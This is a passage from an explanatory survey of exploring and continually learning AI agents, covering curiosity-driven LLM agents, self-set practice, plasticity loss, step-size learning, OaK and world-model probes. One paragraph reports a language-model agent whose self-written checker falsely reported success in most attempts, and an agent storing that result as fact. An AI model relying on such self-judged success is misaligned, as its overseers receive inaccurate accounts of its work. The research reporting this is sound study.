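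The agents had far more to start with than Pierce's critter. Each observation was a text that listed every object with its name, coordinates, size, orientation, shape and colour, so they didn't have to find objects in pixels. They had instructions for using six commands: move to a position, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. A prompt described the agent as naturally curious and easily bored, and the memory file came with advice to distinguish tested facts from guesses. Whenever an agent stopped, an automatic message told it to continue doing whatever it wanted. The language model also had knowledge from its training about towers, bowling and how to run an experiment. The agents chose only what to try and what to write down.

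They stacked cubes, climbed, drew pictures on the ground and invented versions of basketball and bowling. Eight of the thirteen reached the top of the Spire. Cloos and colleagues argue that this behaviour shows several classical signs of play, such as self-imposed rules and activities repeated with variations.

One agent ran something like a scientific experiment after noticing that a block went much higher when it threw it in the middle of a jump. It compared throws at the same speed, and the block peaked at 8.8 units when thrown from the ground and 25.6 when thrown while rising. If the block was taking on the thrower's velocity, a throw made while falling should peak lower than one from the ground. The agent tested this, and the block reached only 8.1. The test was informative because the extra height of a jump would not explain a lower peak.

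The researchers had not known their simulator allowed this. GPT-5.5, which wrote the island's code, had added the effect without being asked. At least six of the thirteen agents discovered the technique.

### What the experience was worth

After the 30 hours, the researchers gave each agent four goals, with one hour and a fresh island per goal. They compared the results with those of thirteen agents that had the same language model and instructions but no memories of the island.

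| Goal | Agents with 30 hours of experience | Agents without experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-cube towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar scores, but two agents managed only 4 cubes | Similar scores, with no tower as low as 4 cubes |
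| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing any platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |

The language model's parameters were the same in both groups, so the difference must come from the files. To test this, Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of one technique from an agent's memory and ran each version five times on each goal. The twelve original cubes are enough for only two towers of five, so an agent must break the rock against something to make cubes for more towers. Without its notes on this, one agent built two towers on average instead of six, while its scores on the other three goals did not change. Without its notes on throwing in mid-jump, another agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire. However, it put more objects on the Spire, perhaps because it went back to carrying and placing them, which is slower but more reliable.

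These tests are good evidence that the agents learned usable facts about the island and stored them in their notes. They don't show that free exploration is an efficient way to learn, because the comparison group had no experience. A fairer test of the agents' choices would give another group 30 hours and have it choose actions at random or based on learning progress.

The curiosity prompt seems to matter less than the language model. Five agents without it, and with a much shorter system prompt, took up about the same range of activities as the agents that had it. Agents based on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 received the full prompt but did much less. Only one of the five GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and none of the five Kimi agents recorded laying out a pattern on the ground. These agents also ran in different coding programs, which may account for part of the gap. Still, the agents'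 preferences among activities seem to come largely from training that the researchers neither designed nor examined, and no formula describes these preferences.

### When a note prevents the test that would correct it

An agent's own notes could also make it perform worse. One agent had written that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. This was false, and deleting the note significantly raised the agent's score for the tallest tower.

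Agent 12 made a more serious mistake. It tried jumping, measured a lift of about 0.02 units and recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing. It later told itself not to waste time trying to get onto the platforms. The other twelve agents recorded that they could reach higher platforms by combining a jump with a move command. Agent 12 never got onto a raised platform in its 30 hours or in the tests afterwards. It spent most of its time arranging cubes into pictures, making a new picture in each of 25 consecutive sessions.

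An agent that is certain jumping cannot work will not jump again, so, like the dogmatic agent in the section on assumptions, it never takes the action that would prove it wrong. A formal rule for seeking information would not necessarily help, because the agent expects to learn nothing from another jump.

Agents sometimes caught their own mistakes. One recorded 50 cycles of juggling, then noticed that the catches were too quick to be real. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. But another compared measurements taken under different conditions and concluded that the ring flew farther because of its aerodynamic shape, although the simulator has no aerodynamics.

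### Practising for a task the agent has seen

Agents on the island explored without knowing what they would later have to do. *RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that explores unfamiliar software with a particular task in mind. Language models play three roles: a curriculum agent invents practice projects, an actor carries them out by writing programs, and a verifier inspects the results. The actor then updates a written memory.

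The curriculum agent is prompted for projects that "improve reusable capability or discriminate an important uncertainty". This criterion is close to information gain, but the language model judges it in words rather than calculating it. For a task about booking train seats, one practice project had the actor watch a page on which seats became free at different times. The columns changed width whenever a free seat appeared, so the actor's fixed grid misread some of them. The actor learned to locate the columns again each time.

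Exploration begins with about eight varied projects, up to four at a time. The agent then attempts the real task, practises whatever caused trouble and tries again, until the curriculum agent sees no further benefit. The main agent doesn't see the official score during this period. For the final test, it starts the task over with its memory frozen.

| Benchmark | Measure | Without exploration | With exploration |
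|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, 82 desktop tasks | Average partial credit | 71.97% | 78.98% |
| | Tasks with full credit | 37.80% | 42.68% |
| Agents' Last Exam, 67 professional tasks | Average partial credit | 83.75% | 84.82% |
| | Tasks with full credit | 49.25% | 50.75% |

The agent earned full credit on four more tasks in OSWorld and one more in Agents' Last Exam. Zhu and colleagues emphasise that its partial-credit scores exceed those published for GPT-6 Astra, 72.60% and 82.26%. But much of that performance comes from the software around the models. Without exploring, the agent was already ahead of Astra on Agents' Last Exam and less than a point behind on OSWorld. The published scores also come from different setups.

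Even the improvement from exploration is less certain than it appears in the table. Only 41 of the OSWorld tasks and 19 of the others have scores with exploration, and the rest keep their old scores. In one documented group, the researchers chose tasks on which the agent had previously scored below full credit. Repeating only those tasks would tend to raise the average even without learning, because a lucky run can improve a score, while tasks with full credit aren't rerun and so their scores can't fall.

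The choice of practice also seems to matter. Across four tasks, the agent averaged 74.5% after both stages of exploration, 65.5% after the varied projects alone and 56.5% after starting directly with the real task. On two of the four, starting directly with the real task led to worse results than not exploring. The researchers picked these tasks from a group that had already shown improvement, so the figures probably overstate the benefit.

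### Practising before the task is known

*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to exploration without a task. Its agents are language models that write control programs for robot arms. In the standard experiments, the agent gets an instruction, such as putting a banana in a bowl, and a separate judge reports how often its program succeeds. In the self-exploration experiments, the agent starts without an instruction or reports from the judge. It looks at a scene, proposes its own practice tasks and judges whether it has succeeded. It then receives the instruction and writes one final program.

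The agent still gets considerable help from tools for outlining objects in images and moving the arm, and from a library of skills that an earlier agent built while practising other tasks with instructions.

To see how far this practice carried over, Wang and colleagues followed one agent based on Claude Opus 5 through a series of cluttered scenes in RoboLab, a simulator it had not used before. The agent maintained a program that accepted any instruction as input. The researchers saved this program after the agent had explored 1, 11, 23 and 35 scenes, and tested each version on the same 44 tasks. Success rose from 15.5% to 31.6%. On twelve scenes the agent had never explored, it rose from 5.8% to 22.5%.

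Most of this improvement came from general skills, especially grasping, where failures fell from 58% to 29% of test episodes. In unexplored scenes, the agent ended with an average success rate of 52% on tasks that needed only routines it had already made work elsewhere, compared with 1% on tasks that needed a routine it had never made work. Exploring a scene made little difference by itself. The researchers tested 33 tasks before and after the agent explored the relevant scene, and 26 results did not change. All these figures come from one agent and one layout per task.

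Not knowing the task greatly reduces success, as the table shows for RoboLab. The last column gives the range of averages for four inherited libraries.

| Language model | Instruction and judge, no library | Instruction and judge, own library | Self-exploration, then one final program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.9% | 68.0% | 23.6–36.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.9% | 42.4% | 16.6–28.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 30.1% | 51.9% | 12.9–36.5% |
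| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 18.3% | 20.3% | 0.0–3.9% |

Agents with an instruction could spend two hours on each task and revise their program using the judge's feedback, so the choice of what to practise explains only part of the gap. Kimi K3 did far worse than Claude Opus 5 when both had instructions and a judge, but about as well when both had to set their own practice. An agent's skill at assigned tasks may therefore be a poor guide to how well it chooses its own.

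### When the agent also decides what counts as success

An agent that invents its practice tasks needs a way to tell whether it has succeeded. One of the Claude Opus 5 agents wrote a checker for this in its first session and tuned it on 16 attempts. Three of those attempts failed, all because the object had not moved, so the checker was never tuned on an object that had moved to the wrong place. It later reported success in 699 attempts, and 91% of those reports were wrong. The agent stopped trying whenever the checker reported success, and it saved the result as a fact in memory that carried over to every later session. The agent scored 4.6% overall, while two agents with the same setup scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

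RSIAgent's separate verifier reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. In some form-filling tasks, the verifier accepted answers that the actor had no evidence for. The actor then saved rules for treating missing information as a valid answer, and the curriculum agent never set a project to test those rules.

The same problem appeared on a physical robot, where agents had instructions and an outside evaluator but had to reset the scene themselves between attempts. In one task, the robot had to push a T-shaped block into a marked position. The block started more than 90 degrees from its target angle in only 10 of Claude Opus 5's 64 practice attempts, but in 6 of the 10 test scenes, which a person set up. Across all the physical tasks, six practice runs ended early because the agent had succeeded ten times in a row, but only one of the six resulting programs succeeded in all ten test scenes.

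Wang and colleagues examined all 116 failures and partial successes on the physical robot. In 87 of them, the program had stopped at a limit, rule or movement that the agent had chosen itself, usually after a single incident during practice. One agent, for example, had kept the gripper vertical and decided that the arm could reach no farther than 0.49 metres. Tilting the gripper by 15 degrees would have extended the reach to 0.56 metres, enough for the two test scenes that the agent failed because of this limit. The researchers recommend scheduling new tests for any rule that an agent bases on one incident, and having an independent check before the agent's own verdict can end its practice.

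## Continuing to learn and changing the learning method

The agents that practised with robot arms improved by rewriting their programs and notes, while the language models behind them stayed the same. In most products based on language models, developers likewise freeze the network's weights, the parameters that scale the signals between its units, when they release it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that when a chatbot seems to remember a user, it is only looking up stored text.

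If the agent's model of the box were a neural network, the agent would have to keep training it while acting. With ordinary training, the network can lose what it already knows and, over a long period, much of its ability to learn. *SoftModel* (2026) notes that protecting old knowledge tends to make new learning harder, a tradeoff researchers call the stability–plasticity dilemma.

### How a network forgets

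Suppose the right half of the box's track is sticky, so a press moves the cart a full step on the left half but only half a step on the right. The agent predicts the size of a step with

step = w₁ + w₂ · R

where R is 1 on the right half and 0 on the left. So far it has practised only on the left, and its weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. The correct values are 1 and −0.5.

The agent now spends a day on the right half. Every press shows that w₁ + w₂ is too large, and ordinary training lowers both weights equally, to 0.75 and −0.25, so that they add up to 0.5. Predictions on the right are then perfect, but when the cart returns to the left half, the model predicts a step of 0.75, although nothing there has changed.

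A neural network can lose what it learned earlier when it is trained on something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989. They trained a small network on sums with the number one and then on sums with the number two, and it soon could no longer do the first set. Large networks have the same problem because they use the same weights for many different situations.

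A common remedy for forgetting is to store old experiences and keep training on them. DreamerV3 does this, and *SoftModel* relies mainly on such "review". But stored experience can go out of date. If a worn wheel has shortened the cart's step everywhere, training on last month's presses teaches the agent the wrong step size.

Another remedy is to train on large batches of varied data, though an agent alone with a box has only one stream of experience. In the 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the researcher Khurram Javed gives the example of Cursor, whose code-completion model learns from many users at once.

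### How a network stops learning

In the best-known experiment on the second problem, published in *Nature* in 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks. In each task, the network had to tell two kinds of photographed object apart. They measured accuracy only on the current task, so forgetting earlier tasks did not lower the score. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a network with no hidden units. A simulated four-legged walker also got worse at learning when the friction of the ground kept changing.

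One cause is dead units, which are stuck at an output of 0. Many networks use units that output max(0, wx + b). If x lies between 0 and 1, w is 1, and training has pushed b down to −2, the output is 0 for every input. A small change in w or b leaves it at 0, so training receives no signal about how to improve the unit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists two other causes, steadily growing weights and features that become redundant, and notes that the three don't always occur together. It also describes how stored experience can do harm. The agent's store starts nearly empty, so training reuses the earliest experiences far more often than later ones, and the network may fit them too closely to recover.

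Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces the units that contribute least. It keeps a running score for each unit,

uᵢ ← η uᵢ + (1 − η) |hᵢ| Σₖ |wᵢₖ|

where hᵢ is the unit's output, wᵢₖ are its outgoing weights, and η, slightly below 1, determines how slowly the score changes. A dead unit's score decays towards zero. Every so often the method gives a low-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the replacement doesn't disturb the network's predictions. It then protects the new unit for a while, because otherwise its low score would get it replaced immediately. With this method, accuracy did not decline over the series of tasks. Shrinking all the weights a little and adding small random changes also helped a good deal.

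Researchers have since tried many variations. In 2025, J. Fernando Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compared replacing whole units with replacing individual weights. Replacing weights worked better in small networks and in those with layer normalisation, a common way of keeping a layer's signals in a standard range. In larger networks without it, the two methods did equally well. Other work from that year keeps each layer from stretching its inputs too much, or uses units based on sines and cosines, which don't go dead. *Sustaining Plasticity via Learnable Wavelet Activations in Continual Learning* (2026) makes the shape of the units' response learnable. *SoftModel* instead proposes adding capacity when learning stalls, in a way that leaves the network's outputs unchanged at the moment of the addition. (AXIOM also grows while it acts, by adding components.)

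Loss of plasticity still has no agreed explanation. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites work that traces it to the curvature of the loss function, which determines how much a small change in the weights can achieve. The classic experiments also used fairly small networks and switched abruptly between tasks. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) studies much larger networks, and *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) studies slower change, which is closer to what the agent would face if the cart's wheel wore down over months.

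### A separate step size for every weight

In the podcast, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The first part of his cure is to give every weight its own step size, the number that determines how far the weight moves in response to an error. On the sticky track, ordinary training lowered w₁ and w₂ equally because they had the same step size. If w₂'s step size were nine times as large as w₁'s, the weights would end at 0.95 and −0.45, and the prediction for the left half would be off by 0.05 instead of 0.25.

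The agent has to learn these step sizes from experience. Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024) show in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* that RMSProp and Adam, the most popular training methods, don't do this well. Both give each weight its own step size by dividing a shared step size by the recent size of that weight's gradient, without checking whether changing the step size reduces the error.

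In their simplest test, a learner has two weights. The correct value of the first is always 0. Every 20 steps, the correct value of the second has an even chance of flipping between −1 and 1. The best constant step sizes are 0 for the first weight and about 0.33 for the second. RMSProp moved both step sizes by similar amounts, and in two of three runs it ended further from the best pair than it had started.

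IDBD, an algorithm that Sutton published in 1992, adjusts the step sizes to reduce the prediction error. It updates each weight wᵢ in four operations:

βᵢ ← βᵢ + θ δ xᵢ hᵢ

αᵢ = exp(βᵢ)

wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢ δ xᵢ

hᵢ ← max(0, 1 − αᵢ xᵢ²) hᵢ + αᵢ δ xᵢ

Here δ is the correct value minus the prediction, xᵢ is the input, αᵢ is the step size, and θ controls how fast the step sizes change. The trace hᵢ records which way the weight has recently been moving.

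Suppose the cart's step has shrunk from 1 to 0.8, the weight is still 1, the input is 1 for each press, and α is 0.1. The first press gives an error of −0.2, which lowers the weight to 0.98 and makes the trace −0.02. The next error is −0.18. The product of this error and the trace is positive, so the step size rises and the agent adjusts to the worn wheel faster. If a weight should stay at 0 and only noise moves it, later errors tend to push it back, so the product is negative on average and the step size shrinks.

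In a larger test, five of the 20 weights kept flipping. IDBD did as well as a version of ordinary training in which the researchers had fixed the 15 constant weights at zero and tuned the step size for the other five. Adam did slightly worse than ordinary training with a single step size.

Another test had one weight following a moving target through noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the target drifts by a random amount with standard deviation σ at each step, the best step size is

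α* = (−σ² + √(σ⁴ + 4σ²)) / 2

The best step size is about 0.10 for σ = 0.1, 0.62 for σ = 1 and 0.91 for σ = 3. Tracking a fast-moving target requires large steps, but the target's movement also causes large errors, and RMSProp takes smaller steps when errors are large. RMSProp therefore changed the step size in the wrong direction, while IDBD followed the best value closely.

All of these tests used linear models. Degris and colleagues describe practical step-size learning in deep networks as an open problem, partly because IDBD is sensitive to θ. When they made the flipping weights ten times smaller or larger, the best θ changed by five orders of magnitude, while the best step size for ordinary training stayed the same.

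Using a learned step size also assumes that a weight will keep changing about as fast as it has in the past. If w₁ has been constant for a year, its step size will be tiny. If the wheel then wears out while the cart is on the right half, the agent will mostly adjust w₂ and wrongly conclude that only the right half has become slower. It can't discover the mistake until it returns to the left half.

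### One feature through the five steps of OaK

Step sizes are one part of Sutton's proposal for a complete agent, the OaK ("Options and Knowledge") architecture. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes an agent that learns a model of the world, keeps learning in every component, learns a separate step size for every weight, and continually creates new abstractions. MIT CSAIL lists five steps for creating these abstractions, which we can follow with a single feature of the box.

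The agent first constructs a feature, perhaps by generating many random thresholds on its position estimate and keeping those that prove useful. One such feature is f, which equals 1 when the position is above 0.95 and 0 otherwise. A person would call f "at the right wall".

The agent then poses a subtask, which is to make f equal 1. Sutton and colleagues proposed in 2023 that such a subtask should still take account of the agent's ordinary rewards. A simplified form of their criterion is

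score = reward collected on the way + value of the final situation + b · f

where b is a bonus for attaining the feature. Suppose each press costs 0.02, the bonus is 1, and the final situation has no other value. With the cart three tenths of the way along the track, seven presses of the second button score 1 − 0.14 = 0.86. Pressing the first button once and then the second eight times scores only 0.82.

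The agent learns an option by practising the subtask. An option is a way of behaving combined with a condition for stopping. Here, the option is to press the second button until f equals 1.

The agent next learns a model of the option. This model predicts where the cart will be when the option stops and what happens on the way, rather than the result of one press. If p is the starting position in tenths of the track, the option takes 10 − p presses, incurs a total penalty of 0.02 (10 − p) and ends at the right wall.

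Finally, the agent plans with the model. Suppose it has a similar option for the left wall, and a bell worth 1 now rings when the cart touches the left wall and then the right one. The agent's state then has to record whether the cart has already touched the left wall. From position 3, ringing the bell takes 13 presses. There are 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, sequences of 13 actions if waiting counts as an action, although a good planner would not have to check them all. The two options give only four sequences of two choices. The agent finds "left wall, then right wall", which earns 1 − 0.26 = 0.74.

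Each of these parts may need to change later. If a worn wheel halves the cart's step, the option still works, because the agent keeps pressing until it reaches the wall. But the option's model still predicts seven presses from position 3 when the cart now needs 14, so the agent has to update the model before it can plan accurately.

### How much of OaK exists

Parts of this sequence have worked in small experiments. Sutton and colleagues (2023) carried out the steps from subtasks to planning in small grid worlds, but they supplied the feature in advance. Continual backpropagation generates features at random and discards the least useful ones. IDBD learns step sizes for linear models. Even together, these results do not demonstrate an agent that carries out all five steps on raw observations with a deep network.

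In the podcast, Sutton says the two main things missing are a reliable way for deep networks to keep learning and a way for agents to find the right abstractions for whatever world they are in. In the next couple of years, he hopes to combine learned step sizes with the generation of new units. The blogger galtay, summarising Sutton's 2025 conference talk on OaK, says it was like listening to someone explain exciting ideas that they haven't completely worked out.

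The robot that used V-JEPA 2 learned a model and then planned with it, contrary to Sutton's further claim that no existing system does this. Mugan's QLAP is a small-scale exception to Javed's narrower claim that no system does so with abstractions it has discovered itself. QLAP planned with thresholds it had found itself, though its inputs already described objects. Javed's claim is more convincing for agents that start from pixels.

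Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies in July 2026 to found Oak Lab in Toronto. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, the company's first research post presents NetworkIDBD, a version of IDBD for neural networks. In the company's tests, NetworkIDBD learned the predictable part of a data stream, while ordinary training fitted much of the noise. The method addresses the gap that Degris and colleagues described, but it covers only step sizes, not creating options or planning.

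BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, citing the company's website, reports that Oak Lab's methods process each observation once, without storing or replaying data. The long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts. Javed says this is impossible with current hardware, because storing that many parameters in memory would probably use more power than that. Sutton expects computers to become about a hundred times more efficient in ten years, so the methods would have to run on roughly 2,000 watts today. Javed believes they can use less, but the company has not yet demonstrated this.

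### A controller that chooses how to learn

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, who compared machine learning to an assembly line, propose a different architecture with three components in their March 2026 paper. System A learns by observation, as V-JEPA 2 does from video. System B learns by acting, as an agent does when it presses buttons to ring the bell. System M decides which of the two should learn, from what data, and when.

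System M receives a few summary signals, such as prediction error, uncertainty or a low battery, and responds by opening and closing connections between the other parts. It does not process the images or motor commands themselves. With the box, it might train System A on a recording of someone else's presses until System A's predictions stopped improving. It could then have System B press the buttons wherever System A was most uncertain. While the battery recharged, it could disconnect the buttons and train both systems on stored experience, as some animals appear to do in their sleep.

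Engineers currently make these decisions. Language models, for instance, first learn to predict text and later learn from rewards, in an order that people fixed beforehand. Dupoux and colleagues want the agent to do the switching itself, using rules that would be hardwired into System M rather than learned during the agent's lifetime. They believe evolution has hardwired such rules in animals.

To find these rules without writing them by hand, Dupoux and colleagues suggest an outer search that imitates evolution. A list of numbers φ, which plays the role of a genome, specifies System M and the starting condition of Systems A and B. Each candidate φ produces a learner that is run for a simulated lifetime, and the search selects values of φ whose learners do well. People would still choose the environments and the measure of success. Because a whole lifetime counts as a single data point, Dupoux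 and colleagues estimate that the search would need millions of lifetimes, each of which includes learning from millions of observations.

The paper contains no experiments and describes its architecture as a blueprint. Its evidence comes mainly from research on animals and children. At six months, for example, babies can tell individual monkey faces apart, but by nine months they have specialised in human ones, which suggests learning by observation. Children learning to walk try rolling and crawling first instead of copying adults, which looks more like learning by action. Infants also prefer to watch sequences of intermediate complexity, which helps them learn. These findings make it plausible that animals combine the two kinds of learning and control their own training data, but they don't show whether a machine with Systems A, B and M would learn better than existing ones.

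Individual pieces have more direct support. In 2017, Jessica Hamrick and colleagues built a controller that decides how long an agent should simulate the results of its actions before acting. Dupoux and colleagues cite several such pieces, but they think fully autonomous learners with broad abilities are probably decades away.

### Whether to start without knowledge of the world

OaK starts with no domain-specific knowledge, and the agent is supposed to find its features and options from experience alone. Dupoux and colleagues make the strongest argument against starting this way, which is that no animal begins life with a randomly connected brain. Each inherits a nervous system that directs its attention, limits its early movements and makes some things much easier to learn than others. An agent without such a start has to learn by trial and error what animals inherit from hundreds of millions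 of years of evolution.

Results from earlier sections support this objection. Bergman's agent needed 150,000 trials to learn how two windows behave, whereas agents based on language models used knowledge of other games to complete unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people did. A physical robot that needed so many trials could break before it learned anything useful.

Sutton replies that prior knowledge and learning don't have to compete. He objects to agents that stop learning, but would be happy to copy a trained agent and let the copies keep learning, so that the long initial period of learning is necessary only once. Sutton and Javed also argue that the world is far too complex for any stock of knowledge to cover, so an agent must be able to replace even its most basic assumptions. Javed mentions people who lose their sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over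 two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet.

The reply gives a good reason for continuing to learn, but it helps less with the first agent, which still has to get through its early experience. Javed says that one can't simply start updating an existing language model with the new algorithms, because these algorithms have to learn the step sizes along with the knowledge. Javed doesn't object to training a new model on the same human data with the new methods, but such an agent would start with human knowledge.

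### Learning rules that a search discovers

In OaK, the step sizes change while the agent acts, but people wrote the formula that changes them. Other researchers have searched for such a formula instead of writing one.

AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and colleagues at Google published in 2020, started from empty programs. Each program had one part to set up its memory, one to make a prediction and one to learn from the correct answer. The search repeatedly copied the better programs and changed them at random. It rediscovered small neural networks and the standard method for training them. The best program was about 84% accurate at telling pairs of image categories apart, compared with about 82% for a human-designed two-layer network. Real and colleagues chose the mathematical operations, the three-part structure and the image tasks, and they scored programs by their accuracy on those tasks.

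DiscoRL, published in *Nature* in 2025 by Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, applies the idea to agents that learn from rewards. Each agent outputs a choice of action and several lists of predictions, some of which have no meaning at the start. A second network, the meta-network, receives the agent's outputs and rewards over a stretch of time and produces targets for those outputs. The agent then adjusts itself to bring its outputs closer to the targets. The meta-network therefore serves as the learning rule, and the researchers trained it to produce agents that earned more reward.

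The search developed one version of the rule on 57 Atari video games. Agents using it averaged 13.86 over the middle half of the results on those games, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the level of a human tester. This was higher than the score of any earlier method, including MuZero, a leading system that people designed. The rule also did well on games that were not used to develop it. Some of the predictions that had no meaning at the start came to change sharply shortly before a reward. The search had therefore helped determine what the agents should predict, a choice designers usually make.

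The designers still chose what kinds of output the agents had, how the meta-network could influence them, which games to use, and total reward as the score. The rule is also fixed once the search is over, so an agent that uses it in a new game changes its weights but not its way of learning.

### Agents that design other models

Coding agents can search through architectures, the arrangements of a network's parts, in a similar way. In 2025, Yixiu Liu and colleagues presented ASI-Arch, in which language models propose a change to an architecture, write the code, train the resulting network and analyse the outcome before proposing another. The team ran 1,773 experiments, which took about 20,000 hours of GPU time, and reported 106 designs that improved on strong existing ones.

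People kept this search narrow. It started from DeltaNet, an existing design, and considered only variants of linear attention, a way for a language model to use earlier parts of a text with less computation. The score combined the network's training loss, its results on standard tests and a language model's rating of the design. Most of the experiments used very small networks, and some of the best of the 1,773 attempts will have scored well by chance, so the number 106 is weak evidence of how many of the designs would help in a large model.

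ASI-Arch can change a network's structure far more freely than DreamerV3, which only adjusts its weights. But the language models that design the networks are separate from them and stay frozen throughout. To use such a search on its own model of the box, an agent would have to decide when its current architecture was the problem, spare the resources for experiments while still acting, and transfer what it already knew to the new network.

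## Testing whether an agent has learned a model of its own

A test has to check whether an agent's model is right and, separately, whether the agent chose it. The agent on the island chose its own model but wrongly decided that jumping was useless for climbing. AXIOM has a suitable model when it describes a simple game as objects with positions and velocities, but people chose that model for it. Most existing tests check whether the model is right.

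### Accurate orbits and five laws of gravity

Good predictions are evidence that an agent has learned a model, but they can mislead. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to many other things. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did has also learned Newton's force.

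A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, was trained on ten million simulated sequences of planets circling a sun. The simulations used Newton's laws but ignored the planets' pull on one another. The transformer learned to predict the next position from the earlier ones. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

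In Newton's mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies make up the state, which determines how they move next. If the network had learned to describe orbits in these terms, it should need only a few examples to learn any other quantity that depends on the state. The researchers tested this with an inductive bias probe. They invented 100 small datasets in which every answer was a function of the true state, trained the network a little further on each, and recorded its answers for other orbits. They compared the network with a learner that received the true state directly. Orbits in similar states should get similar answers, but the network often gave them different ones. It also gave similar answers to orbits in very different states.

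The researchers also trained the network further to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. They then used a program that searches for a short formula to match the network's predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, and none was Newton's. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. For the learner with the true state, the program found the correct law every time.

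Another of their experiments resembles the box. A marker moves along a line of five positions, and the network's only input is the list of moves: left, right or stay. The transformer's top prediction was always a move that the ends of the line allowed. But on the probe, where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.48 for treating sequences that end at the same position alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart. An LSTM, an older kind of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

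Vafa and colleagues suspect that the networks group situations by which moves are legal next. The three middle positions on the line all allow the same moves, so distinguishing them is less useful for predicting one move at a time. They found the same pattern in the board game Othello, where a network reconstructing the board often put pieces in the wrong places but still got the set of legal moves right.

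The probe measures how a network learns something new, so it might miss knowledge that the extra training fails to bring out. The researchers respond that a quantity can be readable from a network's internal numbers even if the network never uses it. In Othello, the networks with better probe scores also did better on new tasks about the board, which supports using the probe as a guide to what a model is good for.

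### How a shorter memory led to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to a few design choices. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of initially random numbers, so the network started with no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. After training, the best linear fit from these lists to the true coordinate explained only 86% of its variation, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud of points. Gravity depends on distance, and a network that represents position this poorly can't calculate distances well.

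In smaller experiments on sine waves, the unexplained share of the variation was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training positions. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

The alternative to bins is to give the network the coordinates themselves, which Vafa's team found worked less well. Liu and colleagues attribute this to small errors that feed into the next prediction and grow. When they added noise to the positions during training, the network learned to tolerate such errors, and coordinates then worked better than bins at every amount of data they tried.

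With these two changes, the network continued orbits by fitting ellipses, as Kepler would have done. The researchers then limited how far back it could look. For a short time step, Newton's laws give approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The planet's acceleration depends only on its current position, so its last two positions are enough to predict the next one. A network given the whole path can instead fit an ellipse without computing the force. According to Liu and colleagues, restricting the network's input to the recent past led it to represent gravitational forces.

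This is good evidence that a general-purpose network can learn Newton's model, at least for one planet around a fixed sun. But the researchers knew which law they hoped to find. An agent in an unfamiliar world would have to decide how much of the past to use, which Hutter's cost function is meant to let it do, and it might never move beyond ellipses if it only minimized prediction error. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, conclude from the original orbit study that training has to encourage explanatory structure, because nobody can extract afterwards what the network never learned. The short-memory network fits that conclusion, because it learned the right model after people chose to limit its memory.

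### Exploring first and answering questions later

The orbit probe works only if the tester knows the true state and can continue the learner's training. That rules out many agents that keep their models in Python or in written notes. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose WorldTest in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*. WorldTest judges an agent only by what it does, so the agent needn't present its model in any particular form.

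The agent first explores an environment without reward. It can reset the environment at any time and decides when to stop exploring. It knows what kind of question will follow but not the question itself. The tester then sets a task in an altered version of the environment. With the box, the tester could cover channel 1 and ask what the channel reads, secretly wear down the cart's wheel and ask when the change happened, or ask the agent to move the cart to a given position.

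AutumnBench applies this procedure to 43 small grid worlds with three challenges each, for 129 problems in total. Most of the grids are 16 by 16 cells. The worlds include simulations of growing plants and sandcastles, games that resemble old Atari titles, and the strategy game Nim. Chance affects what happens in 17 of the worlds.

| Challenge | What the agent has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Masked-frame prediction | Watch a partly covered sequence and choose what is missing from the last frame, from six options | 1 if right, otherwise 0 |
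| Change detection | Play a version in which a rule changes partway, and report when | 1 for the exact step, less if late, 0 if too early |
| Planning | Bring part of the grid into a given arrangement without resetting | 1 if successful, otherwise 0 |

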